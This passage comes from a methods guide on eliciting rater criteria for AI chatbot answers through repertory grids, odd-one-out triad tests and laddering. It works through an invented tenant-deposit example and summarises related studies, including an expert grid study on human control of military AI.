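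A correlation of 1 means two rows rise and fall together perfectly, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. Every row here has an average of 3. On "treats me as an equal", the answers differ from the average by 2, 1, −1, −2, 1 and −1. On liking, they differ by 2, 1, 0, −2, 0 and −1. Multiplying each pair of numbers and adding the results gives 10. Squaring and adding the numbers within each row gives 12 and 10. The correlation is 10 divided by the square root of 12 × 10, or 0.91.

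Only this correlation passes the threshold of 0.81 for six answers. If the two rows were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would turn up by chance about 1% of the time. The figure is nearly 6% for "tells me the next step", just above the usual 5% cutoff, and 21% for "says what it does not know". These figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they treat the answers as a random sample although the developer picked them.

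The negative correlation is still worth asking about, because the rater said she prefers answers that admit uncertainty, yet she liked A and B, which sound sure of everything. She may value candour in principle but find it tiresome in practice, or she may be reacting to the lecturing in C and D, which are the most candid answers and also lecture her the most. Across the six answers, the correlation between candour and being treated as an equal is −0.73. After adjusting for lecturing, the correlation between candour and liking becomes 0.24. Six answers are far too few to trust that figure, but the change of sign shows that the grid can't separate her dislike of hedging from her dislike of being lectured.

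The interviewer can separate them by writing a seventh answer that addresses the tenant as an equal and states its uncertainties plainly. If the rater likes it, the lecturing was the problem. The interviewer should also check whether the construct's two poles are opposites, since an answer could sound sure about the email to send while acknowledging uncertainty about the local rules.

### Clusters and principal components

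A grid with ten answers and fifteen constructs has 105 correlations between its rows, too many to read one at a time. Cluster analysis places similar constructs or answers side by side. A simple version adds up the gaps between each pair of answers' ratings. In the tenant's grid, without the liking ratings, C and F differ by only 2 points, A and B by 3, and B and D by 10. The program joins the closest pair first, then the next closest, and draws the result as a tree. Here A and B form one group, and C, D and F form another. E lies between them, 3 points from F and 4 from A.

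The same procedure works on constructs, except that the direction of the poles is arbitrary. As written, "tells me the next step" and "says what it does not know" are 12 points apart. Reversing the second construct so that 5 means "sounds sure of everything" reduces the distance to 4, the smallest between any two constructs in the grid. For this rater, answers that give a next step also sound sure. *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* warns that the accidental direction of the poles can distort most mathematical analyses of a grid, so either the software has to test both directions or the researcher has to align the poles first.

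Principal component analysis summarises most of the differences in the ratings with a few new dimensions, called components. The first component is the weighted combination of constructs along which the answers vary most, the second is the combination that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. In the tenant's grid, the first component accounts for 79% of the variation and the second for 12%. The first combines treating the tenant as an equal, giving a next step and sounding sure, with answers B and A at one end and D at the other. Plotting the answers on these two components places similar answers close together.

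The map doesn't show why the constructs go together. This rater may associate confidence with practical help, or the developer may not have chosen any answer that was both practical and modest. A large component may also not matter to the rater. The best use of a tree or map is to show it to her, so she can say whether A and B really belong together and what she would call what they share.

### Asking which answer is better first

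A triad question can elicit differences that don't affect what the rater likes. The evaluation grid method, which the Japanese researcher Junichiro Sanui developed from the repertory grid in 1986, starts from her preferences instead. The interviewer asks which of two elements she prefers and why, then ladders in both directions from each reason. As Yoshida, Maekawa and colleagues (2018) explain in *Specifying Kansei Requirements with the Application of Environmental Psychology Research Methods*, the result is a tree diagram that connects concrete features to higher-level reasons. If the tenant's rater preferred A to F because A doesn't tell her off, that reason would go in the middle of the tree.

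Peng and Kojima's 2016 paper, *A Comparable Interpretability Study Between Evaluation Grid Method, Repertory Grid Method*, compared the evaluation grid with triads and free description. Participants gave 26 pictures of living rooms an overall score, produced terms for describing them by one of these methods, and rated the pictures on those terms. Free description yielded 970 terms, the evaluation grid 614 and triads 430. Terms from the evaluation grid were the most closely related to overall scores, while triads and free description did not clearly differ. A further analysis put triads second and free description last, because many of the free-description terms made no difference to how much people liked a room.

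This result is partly due to the method, since asking raters why they like something should produce terms related to liking. It is still useful to a developer who wants criteria that predict which answers people choose. Triads are better when the developer also wants to learn about distinctions on which the rater has no preference yet, or when the rater's first reason for a choice obscures her other reasons. None of these studies compared the methods on AI answers.

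*The Human Creativity Benchmark* follows a similar order but has no interview. Evaluators saw every pairing of four outputs, picked the one they preferred each time, and then described their reasons. They also rated the outputs, but on scales the researchers had chosen. The procedure would be close to a repertory grid if evaluators also gave the opposite of each reason and rated all four outputs on the scale between the two.

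### A grid study of military AI

Between March and May 2024, three researchers in the Netherlands and Australia used grids to find out what experts mean by "meaningful human control" of military AI. This is the principle that people should keep control of moral decisions such as whether to use force. The researchers interviewed twelve specialists in philosophy, engineering and AI, human factors, and the military. The elements were eight systems, including a car, a remotely piloted drone, a small drone that uses face recognition to hunt people, and a "cogwar agent" that spreads false stories on social media.

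Each expert first practised for about ten minutes on a cat, a fish, a dog and an elephant. Over the next hour, the interviewer presented triads of systems and asked the standard question, adding "from a perspective of control". The expert then rated all eight systems from 1 to 5 on each construct and on one the researchers had added, "morally permissible / morally wrong". Finally, the interviewer asked open questions for twenty minutes.

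The twelve grids contained 156 constructs. The researchers sorted 111 of them into 17 shared constructs, of which autonomy, destructiveness, the timing of control and embodiment came up most often. Another 26 came from one expert each, and the researchers set aside 19 as unclear. No construct came up in all twelve interviews. Experts who used the same construct sometimes disagreed about where the systems belonged on it, particularly for trust, team membership and moral sensitivity. In a principal component analysis of all the grids together, the first two components accounted for 70% of the variation.

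The researchers advised against calculating which constructs correlated with moral wrongness, because eight elements are too few and a correlation would not show what caused the judgement. They learned more from the open questions. Some experts thought the face-recognition drone was highly immoral because its software was unreliable, while others saw no fundamental difference between it and a drone that attacks radar stations. Several said they could not judge without knowing how an algorithm had been tested. An interviewer working with AI answers should likewise leave time at the end to ask about surprising ratings.

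The study departs from the usual advice in that few of the experts can have had first-hand experience of all eight systems. One was fictional and was introduced with a clip from *Terminator*. The experts were therefore partly comparing descriptions. Chatbot answers avoid this problem because raters can read them directly. The researchers also gave the experts a diagram of perspectives to consider, such as technology, organisation and context. The constructs were spread evenly across these perspectives, but that may reflect the diagram more than the experts' own ways of thinking.

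### Signs of a bad grid

Vague constructs are the most common problem. A developer can't learn what to change from "good / bad" or "natural / unnatural". Ratings on such constructs tend to match overall liking almost perfectly, and the rater can't point to a sentence that shows the difference. *Exploring the Design Space of Aesthetics* recommends questioning abstract constructs until a more concrete one emerges. For example, the interviewer can ask what in answer A makes it sound natural and record the reply as a separate construct.

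Other constructs are clear but purely factual, such as "uses bullet points / uses paragraphs". Feixas and Alvarez give the example of hair colour, which seldom matters in therapy. The warning sign is a rater who has no preferred pole or has to think about which one to choose. The interviewer should ask the rater whether the difference matters to her before deleting the construct. She may take bullet points as a sign that an answer is easy to follow while she is on the phone to the landlord.

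Near-identical answers make a rater hesitate, say that all three are the same, or fall back on trivial differences such as a greeting. Their columns in the finished grid are almost identical, which makes the statistics misleading, because seven answers that include two near-copies contain little more information than six. The remedy is to replace one of them, preferably after a trial session with a colleague. An answer that is much worse than the others can produce the same contrast in every triad that contains it. If that happens, the interviewer should set it aside for a few rounds.

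Leading by the interviewer is harder to spot because the finished grid looks normal. The interviewer chooses which AI answers to compare, words the question and decides what to write down, although EduTech Wiki quotes a claim that grids are free of researcher bias. Rajpura and Meena (2026), in *From Dyad to Triad*, identified three ways interviewers distorted what people told them. In that study, which did not use a grid, a rehabilitation physician and a neurologist showed videos to three stroke survivors and three family caregivers and asked what a brain-controlled rehabilitation device should explain to its users.

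The researchers call one problem normative bias. A patient said twice that she wanted a small report, but the interviewer summed up by saying that "they" wanted a full one. Rajpura and Meena think technical experts tend to treat a wish for simplicity as a failure to understand. The same thing happens in a grid interview when a rater says "short" and the interviewer writes "lacks detail". Shaw and McKnight's rule is to write down the person's own words without prompting. Reading both poles back to the rater lets her correct them.

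Hypothesis confirmation bias occurs when an interviewer passes over an answer that doesn't fit expectations. One patient said it was a good thing for the machine to know his other thoughts. The interviewer, who had expected worries about privacy, immediately turned to another participant to elicit them. Rajpura and Meena advise asking more questions after a surprising reply. If the rater in the tenant example had said she likes being lectured, the interviewer should have asked what she gets from it, not whether she had mixed up the poles.

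The third problem, which they call the presence effect, is that participants' answers can depend on who is in the room. A doctor asked participants whether they would trust a doctor or the machine's score, then told them, "If I wasn't here, you'd say machine." A rater may be just as polite about a chatbot if its developer conducts the interview. An interviewer from outside the team would help, as would telling the rater that nobody present wrote the answers, if that is true.

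The study had six participants at one clinic, so it can't show how common these biases are. The interviewers had no script, and Rajpura and Meena could not tell whether the biases came from clinical habits or from a poor grasp of the subject. They drew their evidence from recordings and transcripts, and a developer can do the same. If the interviewer used a word in the grid before the rater did, it is a supplied criterion.

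## Finding dimensions from odd-one-out choices

In an odd-one-out test, raters see the same kind of triads as in a grid interview but don't have to put the differences into words. They only pick the output that differs most from the other two. From many such choices, a program works out how similar the outputs are and how many dimensions are needed to explain the choices. This suits people who can tell good replies from bad ones but can't explain the difference, like the participants who reviewed a hospital chatbot.

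Picking the odd one out is the same as picking the most similar pair. Some studies instead show a reference item and ask which of two candidates is closer to it. That question is simpler, but each answer reveals less because it ranks one pair above only one other pair, not above two others. Both versions have advantages over asking people to rate similarity on a scale. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) points out that raters don't have to agree on how to use a scale, or even know how similar two things seem to them.

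### How many triads to show

A set of n outputs contains n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triads, which is 1,330 for 21 outputs. The full set of triads shows each pair of outputs n−2 times, once with each possible third output. A balanced design uses fewer triads but still shows every pair the same number of times, usually written λ (lambda). There are n(n−1)/2 pairs and each triad contains three of them, so a balanced design needs λn(n−1)/6 triads.

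| Outputs | All triads | Each pair once (λ = 1) | Each pair twice (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 84 | 12 | 24 |
| 15 | 455 | 35 | 70 |
| 21 | 1,330 | 70 | 140 |
| 45 | 14,190 | 330 | 660 |

Balanced designs don't exist for every combination of n and λ. With λ = 1, n must leave a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 6, and with λ = 2, it must leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3. Twenty meets neither condition and needs λ = 6, or 380 triads, so a developer who has 20 outputs should add or drop one.

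Burton and Nerlove (1976), in *Balanced Designs for Triad Tests*, tested several triad designs on nine vegetable names and compared the results with those from the full set of triads. Balanced designs that showed each pair at least twice (λ ≥ 2) gave results that correlated highly with the full set, but those that showed each pair once (λ = 1) were unreliable. Unbalanced designs did worse than balanced ones. The twelve triads described earlier for nine answers show each pair only once, so they are enough to prompt constructs in an interview but not to measure similarity.

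One likely reason is that the third item changes what people compare. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, people judged chrome similar to moonstone when the third item was paper, but not when it was tin. With λ = 1, each pair appears with only one other item, so its score depends entirely on that item.

Another way to shorten the test is to leave out some items. *Assessing complex belief structures with the triads task* compared the two approaches on concepts from open science and digitization, and found that balanced designs saved more trials. Researchers can also divide the triads among raters. *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations* randomly split all 14,190 triads of 45 objects into 43 sets of 330 and gave each participant one set. This produces a map for the group but reveals little about any one person.

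### From choices to a map

The simplest score for a pair, which *From photos to sketches* uses, is the share of the triads containing that pair in which people chose the third item as the odd one out. For example, the six answers to the tenant need ten triads at λ = 2. In this invented example, the rater keeps together the two answers in each triad whose ratings were closest in her grid. She resolves two ties by keeping B with E.

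| Triad | Odd one out | Triad | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, F | F | A, B, D | D |
| B, C, F | B | B, C, E | C |
| C, D, F | D | A, C, D | A |
| D, E, F | D | B, D, E | D |
| A, E, F | A | A, C, E | C |

A and B appear together twice, and she keeps them together both times, so their similarity is 1. The pairs B-E, E-F and C-F also score 1. A-E and C-D score 0.5, and the other nine pairs score 0.

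Multidimensional scaling turns these scores into a map. The program starts with the outputs in arbitrary positions, checks whether more similar pairs are closer together than less similar ones, and moves the points to reduce the number and size of the errors. The map can be a line, a plane or a space with more dimensions. A line is enough here because, with suitable gaps, the order D, C, F, E, B, A puts every pair that scores 1 closer together than any pair that scores 0.5, and every pair that scores 0.5 closer together than any pair that scores 0.

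The rater's overall liking rises along this line, with a correlation of 0.91 between an answer's place in the order and her score for it. Like the first principal component of her grid, the line merges her three constructs, but the choices alone don't show what the line measures. They also don't show that she uses only one dimension, because a line can easily fit just ten choices.

With more data, a researcher can choose the number of dimensions by fitting maps to some of the choices and testing how well they predict the rest. *Estimating the perceived dimension of psychophysical stimuli using triplet accuracy* tested such a procedure on simulated choices. The procedure found the right number when there were enough trials and little noise, and otherwise tended to find too few. Extra trials only partly made up for noise, so clear instructions and attentive raters are a better use of effort.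 If a map predicts the choices used to fit it much better than the remaining ones, the researcher probably needs more trials.

### Learning dimensions directly

The axes of a map from multidimensional scaling have no meaning of their own, because rotating the map leaves all the distances unchanged. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a model that avoids this problem. The model gives each object a number, zero or higher, on each dimension. To find the similarity of two objects, it multiplies their numbers on each dimension and adds up the results, so two objects are similar if both score high on the same dimensions.

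The model then predicts how often people will keep each pair together by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the pair's similarity and dividing by the total for all three pairs. Similarities of 2, 1 and 0 give predictions of 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the objects' numbers to make people's actual choices as likely as possible, while a penalty pushes most of these numbers to zero. Rotating the dimensions would replace many of the zeros with other values, so the penalty favours particular dimensions, each of which tends to apply to a recognisable group of objects.

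Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, applied the model to photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. The data were 1.46 million choices from around 5,000 people, covering 0.14% of the possible triads. The model started with 90 dimensions and kept 49. People gave most of the 49 consistent labels, such as "food-related" or "red" (Riesenhuber, 2020, *How the mind sees the world*). The researchers also collected 43,200 choices covering every triad of 48 objects. The model predicted the similarities calculated from these choices almost as accurately as was possible, given how much people's choices differed.

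The number of dimensions found depends partly on the amount of data. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) increased the total to 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people and found 66 dimensions. Some of the new ones came from splitting old ones, such as a mixed dimension that separated into "plant-related" and "green". Yet the larger model predicted individual choices no better than the smaller one (64.1% against 64.6%, where guessing would give 33%). A developer with 21 answers and a few hundred choices can expect a handful of dimensions at most, some of them mixtures.

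### How consistent people are

When Hebart and colleagues repeated triads in the 2023 study, people made the same choice 86% of the time. This probably overestimates their consistency, because the repeats came only 16 to 20 triads later and people may have remembered their answers. Because people differed from one another, a single model for everyone could be at most about 68% accurate. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from people seeing the objects differently, which such a model treats as noise.

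Results are also fairly stable over a longer period. In a second paper, *Assessing complex belief structures with the triads task*, 56 people repeated the task after two weeks. The correlation between each person's two sets of similarity scores averaged 0.78.

Colón and Rogers (2025), in *Finding motifs in mental representations of faces, places, and objects*, made a separate map for each person. Participants saw 32 AI-generated images of faces, places or objects and made 610 choices in about half an hour. For faces, the maps fell into three groups. One group's map distinguished race, gender and age almost perfectly but hardly distinguished city from countryside. Another group's map captured race and setting but not gender or age. Each person's own map predicted their choices best. For faces and objects, but not for places, maps from the same group predicted a person's choices better than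 maps from other groups.

This could help a developer whose raters disagree, because it can reveal groups who use different dimensions without asking raters to explain their choices. But Colón and Rogers designed the images to vary in five known ways, so they could check which ones each group's map captured. To identify the dimensions behind judgments of ordinary chatbot answers, a developer would have to label the answers first or ask the raters.

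### Stories, images and chatbot answers

Few studies have used triads to compare AI outputs. In *Material fictions*, people judged which of two images was closer in material to a third. Some of the images came from the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) used stories of a few hundred words by people and language models. Annotators in India and Nigeria read a reference story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. The format came from *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a shared task on story similarity.

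Two annotators, one from each country, judged each of 100 triads and agreed on 86. When three different models had written the stories, agreement was 76%, about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. When the reference came from a model, annotators chose a different model's story over a human one 91% of the time. D K and Hatzel counted these choices to find out whether models tell similar stories, and did not derive dimensions from them. Nobody seems to have published a set of dimensions for chatbot answers based on odd-one-out choices.

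One obstacle is reading time. D K and Hatzel estimated four minutes per triad, while the participants who compared images needed about three seconds. At that rate, the 140 triads for 21 outputs would take more than nine hours. Twenty raters could split them and do seven each in under half an hour, but then the developer couldn't make a map for each rater. A grid gives one person's constructs in an hour or two.

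Using a language model to make the choices would save time but could change the dimensions. GPT-5 agreed with the human annotators' choices 81% of the time overall, but only 68% when three different models had written the stories. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), a study of word triads, people sometimes matched words by association, such as "cat" with "meow", while models more often matched them by type, such as "cat" with "rat". The evidence for this difference is a small set of examples.

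### When similarity is not what matters

People may base their choices on differences they don't care about. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight annotators rate how similar 90 pairs of AI responses were, first overall and then separately for meaning and form. Similarity in meaning mattered most to the overall ratings, but form also contributed. Ratings of form correlated most strongly with whether both responses used lists (0.59), and also correlated with response length (0.41). The annotators rated pairs, but odd-one-out choices could easily produce a dimension for bullet points too.

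They could also miss a very important difference. Two letters to the landlord may be identical except that one gives the wrong deadline, so the tenant could use only one of them. Most raters would still choose the third answer as the odd one out, whatever it was.

The instructions can direct raters' attention. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* used three versions of the task, which asked people to compare objects by appearance, by concept or by the setting where they would find them. A developer could ask which answer differs most "in what it would do for you". As in a grid interview, a phrase that is too narrow would supply the criterion the task is meant to elicit. The developer can leave the comparison open by collecting a separate score for how much the rater likes each output, then check which dimensions predict liking.

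Someone still has to name the dimensions before they go into a rubric. If the developer names them, the words are no longer the rater's. A better method is to show raters the outputs at each end of a dimension and ask what distinguishes them, which is close to asking for a construct in a grid. Raters may be able to use a dimension before anyone has named it. Riesenhuber reports that people in the 2020 study rated objects on the model's dimensions after seeing only examples of objects that scored high and low, and that these ratings predicted other people's judgments of how similar the objects were.

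Odd-one-out choices are most practical for outputs that people can take in at a glance, such as images, headlines or one-line replies. For longer answers, a grid is usually better. Raters can also sort longer answers into piles, which saves them from rereading each one in triad after triad, but sorting may not produce the same dimensions. Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues (2025), in *What does perceived similarity measure?*, compared eight similarity tasks with 100 people each. For photographs of natural objects, sorting mainly captured what the objects were, while odd-one-out and other choice tasks also captured how they looked.

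## Laddering from a criterion to the reasons behind it

A developer may know that a rater prefers answers that tell her the next step without knowing why she wants one or what she would count as one. Laddering up means asking why until the rater reaches something she wants for its own sake, and laddering down means asking what in the answer shows the quality until she names something that another person could find in the text.

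### Where the method comes from

Dennis Hinkle devised laddering for a doctoral thesis in 1965. According to *Hinkle's theory of construct implications*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, Hinkle is said to have told his supervisor, Kelly, that he had never made clear what a construct was, and Kelly suggested that Hinkle sort it out himself. Hinkle proposed that the meaning of a construct lies in what it implies and what implies it. He had people compare themselves with two people they knew, which gave ten constructs. For each construct, he asked which pole they would rather have describe them and why. Their reasons gave another ten constructs, which were more abstract.

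Hinkle expected the abstract constructs to have more implications than the ones people started with, and later studies supported him. He also argued that people are more resistant to changing the abstract ones. If the same holds for judging AI answers, a rater's reasons should be more stable than her preferences about layout, but this research concerned how people see themselves and others.

The method has no formal instructions, according to the encyclopaedia's entry *Laddering*, but the interviewer needs to know which pole the person prefers. When Stojnov and colleagues laddered "war / peace" with Serbs in the 1990s, the resulting constructs included "surviving / being slaughtered", with war on the side of survival. An interviewer who assumed that everyone prefers peace would have started from the wrong pole. In 1993 Robert Neimeyer adapted the procedure for people who cannot say which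 pole they prefer, and his version could help with constructs such as "blunt / flattering".

### One ladder in both directions

This ladder continues the invented example of the rater who compared six answers about a withheld deposit and said she preferred answers that tell her the next step. It goes up from that preference, her construct, to a value, and down to a feature of the text.

| Level | What she says | Question that led to it |
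|---|---|---|
| Value | I stand on my own feet | Why does it matter not to borrow? |
| Consequence | I don't have to borrow from my sister | Why does it matter to get the money soon? |
| Consequence | I get the deposit back before my next rent is due | Why is it good to write tonight? |
| Consequence | I write to the landlord tonight instead of putting it off | Why do you prefer an answer that tells you the next step? |
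| **Construct** | **tells me the next step / leaves me to work it out** | |
| Feature | It tells me to do one particular thing | What in the answer shows that? |
| Feature | It names an action, who to contact and a date | How could someone else spot that? |

The bottom of the ladder belongs in the rubric. Two people may disagree about whether an answer helps a tenant stand on her own feet, but they can both check whether it names an action, a person to contact and a date. The interviewer can test this wording against the ratings in the rater's grid. She gave 5 to answer B, which has all three features, 4 to A, which has no date, and 1 to D, which has none of them. But F also names an action and someone to contact, an advice line, and she gave it only 3. When asked why, she says that phoning an advice line is a way to find out the next step, not the step itself. The interviewer therefore needs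 to add to the criterion that the action must move the claim forward.

The top of the ladder is too vague to score, but it helps explain disagreements. The first rater in the tenant example wanted to be addressed as an equal, and her ladder, like the other rater's, ended at not depending on anyone. In preference pairs, the two raters would seem to want different things. Their ladders show that they want them for much the same reason, so an answer that gives a clear next step without a lecture might suit both.

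Laddering can also show that two raters want the same thing for different reasons. A third rater might want a next step because the dispute keeps her awake and she wants it to be over. She might be happiest with advice to accept half the deposit, which the rater who needs the money for rent would hate. If the criterion were only that an answer gives a next step, that advice would count as satisfying both of them.

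### Means-end chains

Market researchers took up laddering to find out why people buy things. In 1982 Jonathan Gutman proposed that people choose a product's attributes for their consequences, and want those consequences because they serve personal values. This sequence of attribute, consequence and value is called a means-end chain. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) gives the example of a woman who preferred flavoured crisps. They taste strong, so she eats fewer, doesn't get fat and keeps a better figure, which supports her self-esteem. A manufacturer who knew only that she liked a strong taste might not have realised that she wanted to eat less.

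For an AI answer, the attributes are features of the text, the consequences are what happens to the reader, and the values are what the reader ultimately hopes to gain. Reynolds and Gutman's interviews took 60 to 75 minutes. About three-quarters of people produced two or three ladders, and the rest could not get beyond one. An interviewer who has spent an hour on a grid therefore has to choose which constructs to ladder, for example by asking the rater to score each one's importance.

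Asking "Why is that important to you?" soon stops working if the first distinction a person makes is too obvious. When Gutman and colleagues asked people to compare fast-food restaurants, people said that some sold hamburgers and others chicken, and could go no further. The researchers then described an occasion, such as a mother stopping for lunch with her children after shopping, and asked people to compare the restaurants for that occasion. A rater could likewise compare AI answers for a particular situation, such as reading them on a bus just after getting a text from the landlord.

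If a rater gets stuck, the interviewer can ask what would happen without the quality. One drinker in Reynolds and Gutman's examples could say only that he enjoyed a satisfying wine cooler after work. When the interviewer asked what he would drink instead, he said beer, which he found hard to stop drinking. He would then fall asleep early and miss the chance to talk to his wife. The interviewer can also ask why the person doesn't choose the alternative or how their habits have changed, or wait in silence.

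Some of these techniques produce a ladder that isn't really the person's own. In another of Reynolds and Gutman's examples, a respondent drank wine coolers at friends' parties "just because they have them". The interviewer asked why the friends served them, and the respondent guessed that it was to impress people and probably had to do with the friends' self-esteem. Reynolds and Gutman recorded a ladder ending in self-esteem, although the respondent was speculating about someone else. An interviewer can also reveal a personal fact, usually a made-up one, to put people at ease about sensitive subjects. Reynolds and Gutman call this the most dangerous option, and interviewers asking about chatbot answers shouldn't need it.

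### From ladders to a map

To combine many people's ladders, a researcher first sorts all their answers into codes. "I write tonight" and "I stop putting it off" might both become "I act sooner". Each code has to be broad enough to cover answers from several people. Reynolds and Gutman merged not getting too tired, not getting too drunk and not saying dumb things into "avoids the negatives of alcohol", because each alone would have been too rare to appear in the results.

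Merging can also hide what people want. Kilwinger and van Dam (2021), in *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited*, studied how 31 Ugandan farmers chose where to get banana plants. They compared keeping opposites such as "dark peel" and "light peel" as separate codes with merging them into "peel colour". The merged code shows that colour matters, but not which colour the farmers want. Merging "short" and "thorough" into "length" would likewise hide which of the two raters want in an AI answer. In the farmer study, two researchers coded the ladders independently and went back to the transcripts when they disagreed.

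Suppose 20 raters each give one ladder about the tenant's answers. These ladders, already coded, are invented.

| Ladder, from feature to value | Raters |
|---|---|
| names the next step → I act sooner → not depending on anyone | 6 |
| names the next step → I act sooner → peace of mind | 3 |
| doesn't tell me off → I read to the end → I act sooner → not depending on anyone | 4 |
| doesn't tell me off → I read to the end → peace of mind | 2 |
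| doesn't tell me off → not depending on anyone | 2 |
| admits doubt → I read to the end → peace of mind | 2 |
| admits doubt → peace of mind | 1 |

The next step is to count how often each code leads to each other code. A link is direct if one code comes immediately after the other in a ladder, and indirect if other codes come between them. The counts go into a table called an implication matrix. Each cell below shows the number of direct links before the slash and the number of indirect links after it.

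| From ↓ to → | I read to the end | I act sooner | not depending on anyone | peace of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| names the next step | – | 9 / 0 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 3 |
| doesn't tell me off | 6 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 2 |
| admits doubt | 2 / 0 | – | – | 1 / 2 |
| I read to the end | – | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 4 / 0 |
| I act sooner | – | – | 10 / 0 | 3 / 0 |

The researcher then chooses a cutoff and draws an arrow for every link that occurs at least that often. This produces a hierarchical value map, with features at the bottom and values at the top. If only direct links are counted, a cutoff of 2 keeps eight of the nine different links and drops the one from "admits doubt" straight to "peace of mind", which only one rater made.

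With a cutoff of 3, "admits doubt" disappears from the map. The two remaining features, a next step and not being told off, both lead to acting sooner, which leads to not depending on anyone. The map's six arrows still cover 36 of the 41 direct links, or 88%.

With a cutoff of 5, only three arrows remain, covering 61% of the links. One chain runs from a next step to acting sooner and then to independence. The other runs from not being told off to reading to the end, without reaching independence. The arrows therefore no longer show that raters want a next step and not being told off for the same reason. Counting direct and indirect links together would restore this finding, because six raters linked not being told off to independence either directly or indirectly.

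Researchers choose the cutoff by judgement, and Kilwinger and van Dam report no agreed formal rule. For a sample of 50 to 60 people, Reynolds and Gutman suggest trying several values between 3 and 5, or roughly 5 to 10% of the sample. The same proportion of 20 raters would be 1 or 2, so a cutoff of 5 is far too strict here. Any cutoff removes what few people mention, whether or not it is important. Three of the 20 raters wanted answers to admit doubt, and a developer might well care about that more than anything else on the map.

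Maps can also show chains that nobody gave. With a cutoff of 3, a reader can follow the arrows from "doesn't tell me off" through "I read to the end" and "I act sooner" to "peace of mind", but no rater's ladder contained that whole chain. Similarly, Reynolds and Gutman's own example map, based on 67 hypothetical ladders about wine coolers, connects "crisp" to "accomplishment" and "self-esteem", although neither value appears in a ladder with "crisp". Before acting on a chain, a developer should check the indirect links between its two ends and read some of the original ladders.

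If raters give several ladders each, the researcher must also decide whether to count a link every time someone mentions it or once per person. Kilwinger and van Dam found that software packages differ on this. To study how people evaluate a product, Kilwinger and van Dam recommend counting people and using narrow codes. To study why people value it, they recommend counting mentions and using broader codes. For a rubric, counting people makes more sense because it stops one talkative rater from dominating the map. Foolen-Torgerson and Kilwinger (2023) offer *MECAnalysisTool*, a set of Excel files that turns coded ladders into maps.

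A missing link is hard to interpret. Kilwinger and van Dam imagine two groups of farmers. Both say that using less pesticide saves money, but only one adds that it is better for health. The other group may care less about health, may not know about the risk, or may be organic farmers who never consider pesticides. The same three explanations could apply to raters who don't connect "admits doubt" with avoiding a costly mistake. Explaining the risk to them and asking again would show whether they had not known about it.

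### Interviews, questionnaires and tick-box tables

Soft laddering is done by interview and lets people answer freely and give several reasons for one thing. Kilwinger and van Dam cite advice to use it for exploratory studies and for samples of fewer than 50. Hard laddering makes people give one reason at a time, each more abstract than the last, usually by filling in boxes on a questionnaire. It is much cheaper for large samples. Researchers used such a questionnaire to collect 1,828 ladders from 421 smokers, more than four per person. But with a questionnaire, researchers can't ask what someone means by "better", and people may write something just because a box is empty.

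In *A hard look at hard laddering*, Phillips and Reynolds (2009) argue that results are easier to interpret when a study meets the method's basic assumptions. They also call for more work to validate both hard and soft laddering.

The association pattern technique uses tables instead of ladders. The researcher prepares one table of attributes against consequences and another of consequences against values, and people tick the links that apply to them. This produces numbers that are easy to compare, and *Quantifying consumers motivational structures for food products* describes using it in Europe and China. However, the tables can take a lot of work to fill in, since with the seven attributes, twelve consequences and four values in the wine cooler example, each person would have to consider 132 cells.

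Because the technique supplies all the reasons, people may tick links that sound sensible but had never occurred to them. Keeping the tables separate also loses information. If a rater ticks "names the next step → I act sooner" in one table and "I act sooner → peace of mind" in the other, nobody can tell whether she had next steps in mind the second time. The technique is best used after soft laddering, to find out how common known links are. A developer who only wants to know what a few dozen users look for in an answer has little reason to go beyond interviews.

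### Where ladders go wrong

Asking "why" repeatedly pressures people to come up with a reason. A rater who likes bullet points because they are easy to read may invent a link to her self-respect if the interviewer keeps asking. Kilwinger and van Dam note that studies of user experience tend to produce short ladders with many attributes and few values, and studies of chatbot answers may well do the same. A short ladder is an acceptable result. The interviewer should mark any answer that came only after several prompts, so the researcher can leave it out and see whether the map changes.

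Even sincere answers may not describe how people choose. Reynolds and Gutman report that people are not very good at recognising which of their own distinctions best separates the brands they prefer. They conclude that researchers should be suspicious of self-report ratings, and the same caution applies to ladders. A developer can test a ladder by writing two outputs that differ only in the feature at the bottom of the ladder and seeing which one the rater picks.

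Some ladders are circular. A rater might want a next step so that she feels in control, and want to feel in control so that she knows what to do next. These are probably two descriptions of the same thing, and asking what would happen without either of them may help her reach a further reason. If both go into the matrix separately, the map will have arrows in both directions between them and no clear top.

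Other ladders all end in happiness. If every rater's ladder reaches it, the discovery that two raters want different things for the same reason is trivial. It is more useful to stop one step earlier, where raters' reasons still differ and can help someone write a better answer. A developer who learns that a rater values "not depending on anyone" can see that the answer should include a letter the tenant can send herself, whereas "happiness" doesn't suggest any particular change.

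People also often have more than one reason for the same preference. The tenant might want a next step because it gets her to act and because it shows that the AI system has understood her problem. If the interviewer puts both reasons in a single line, the ladder will imply that feeling understood makes her act, which she never said. Kilwinger and van Dam followed up each reason separately and recorded a forked ladder. Following a 1995 paper by Grunert and Grunert, they point out that even then one interview covers only part of a person's web of reasons.

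Laddering also has an ethical limit, because questions about goals and values can quickly reach beliefs that people would rather not discuss. *Advanced*, a set of notes on the method by one laddering program's designers, explains that a human interviewer can notice this and stop but software cannot. Their program therefore stops after two levels.

### The moral graph

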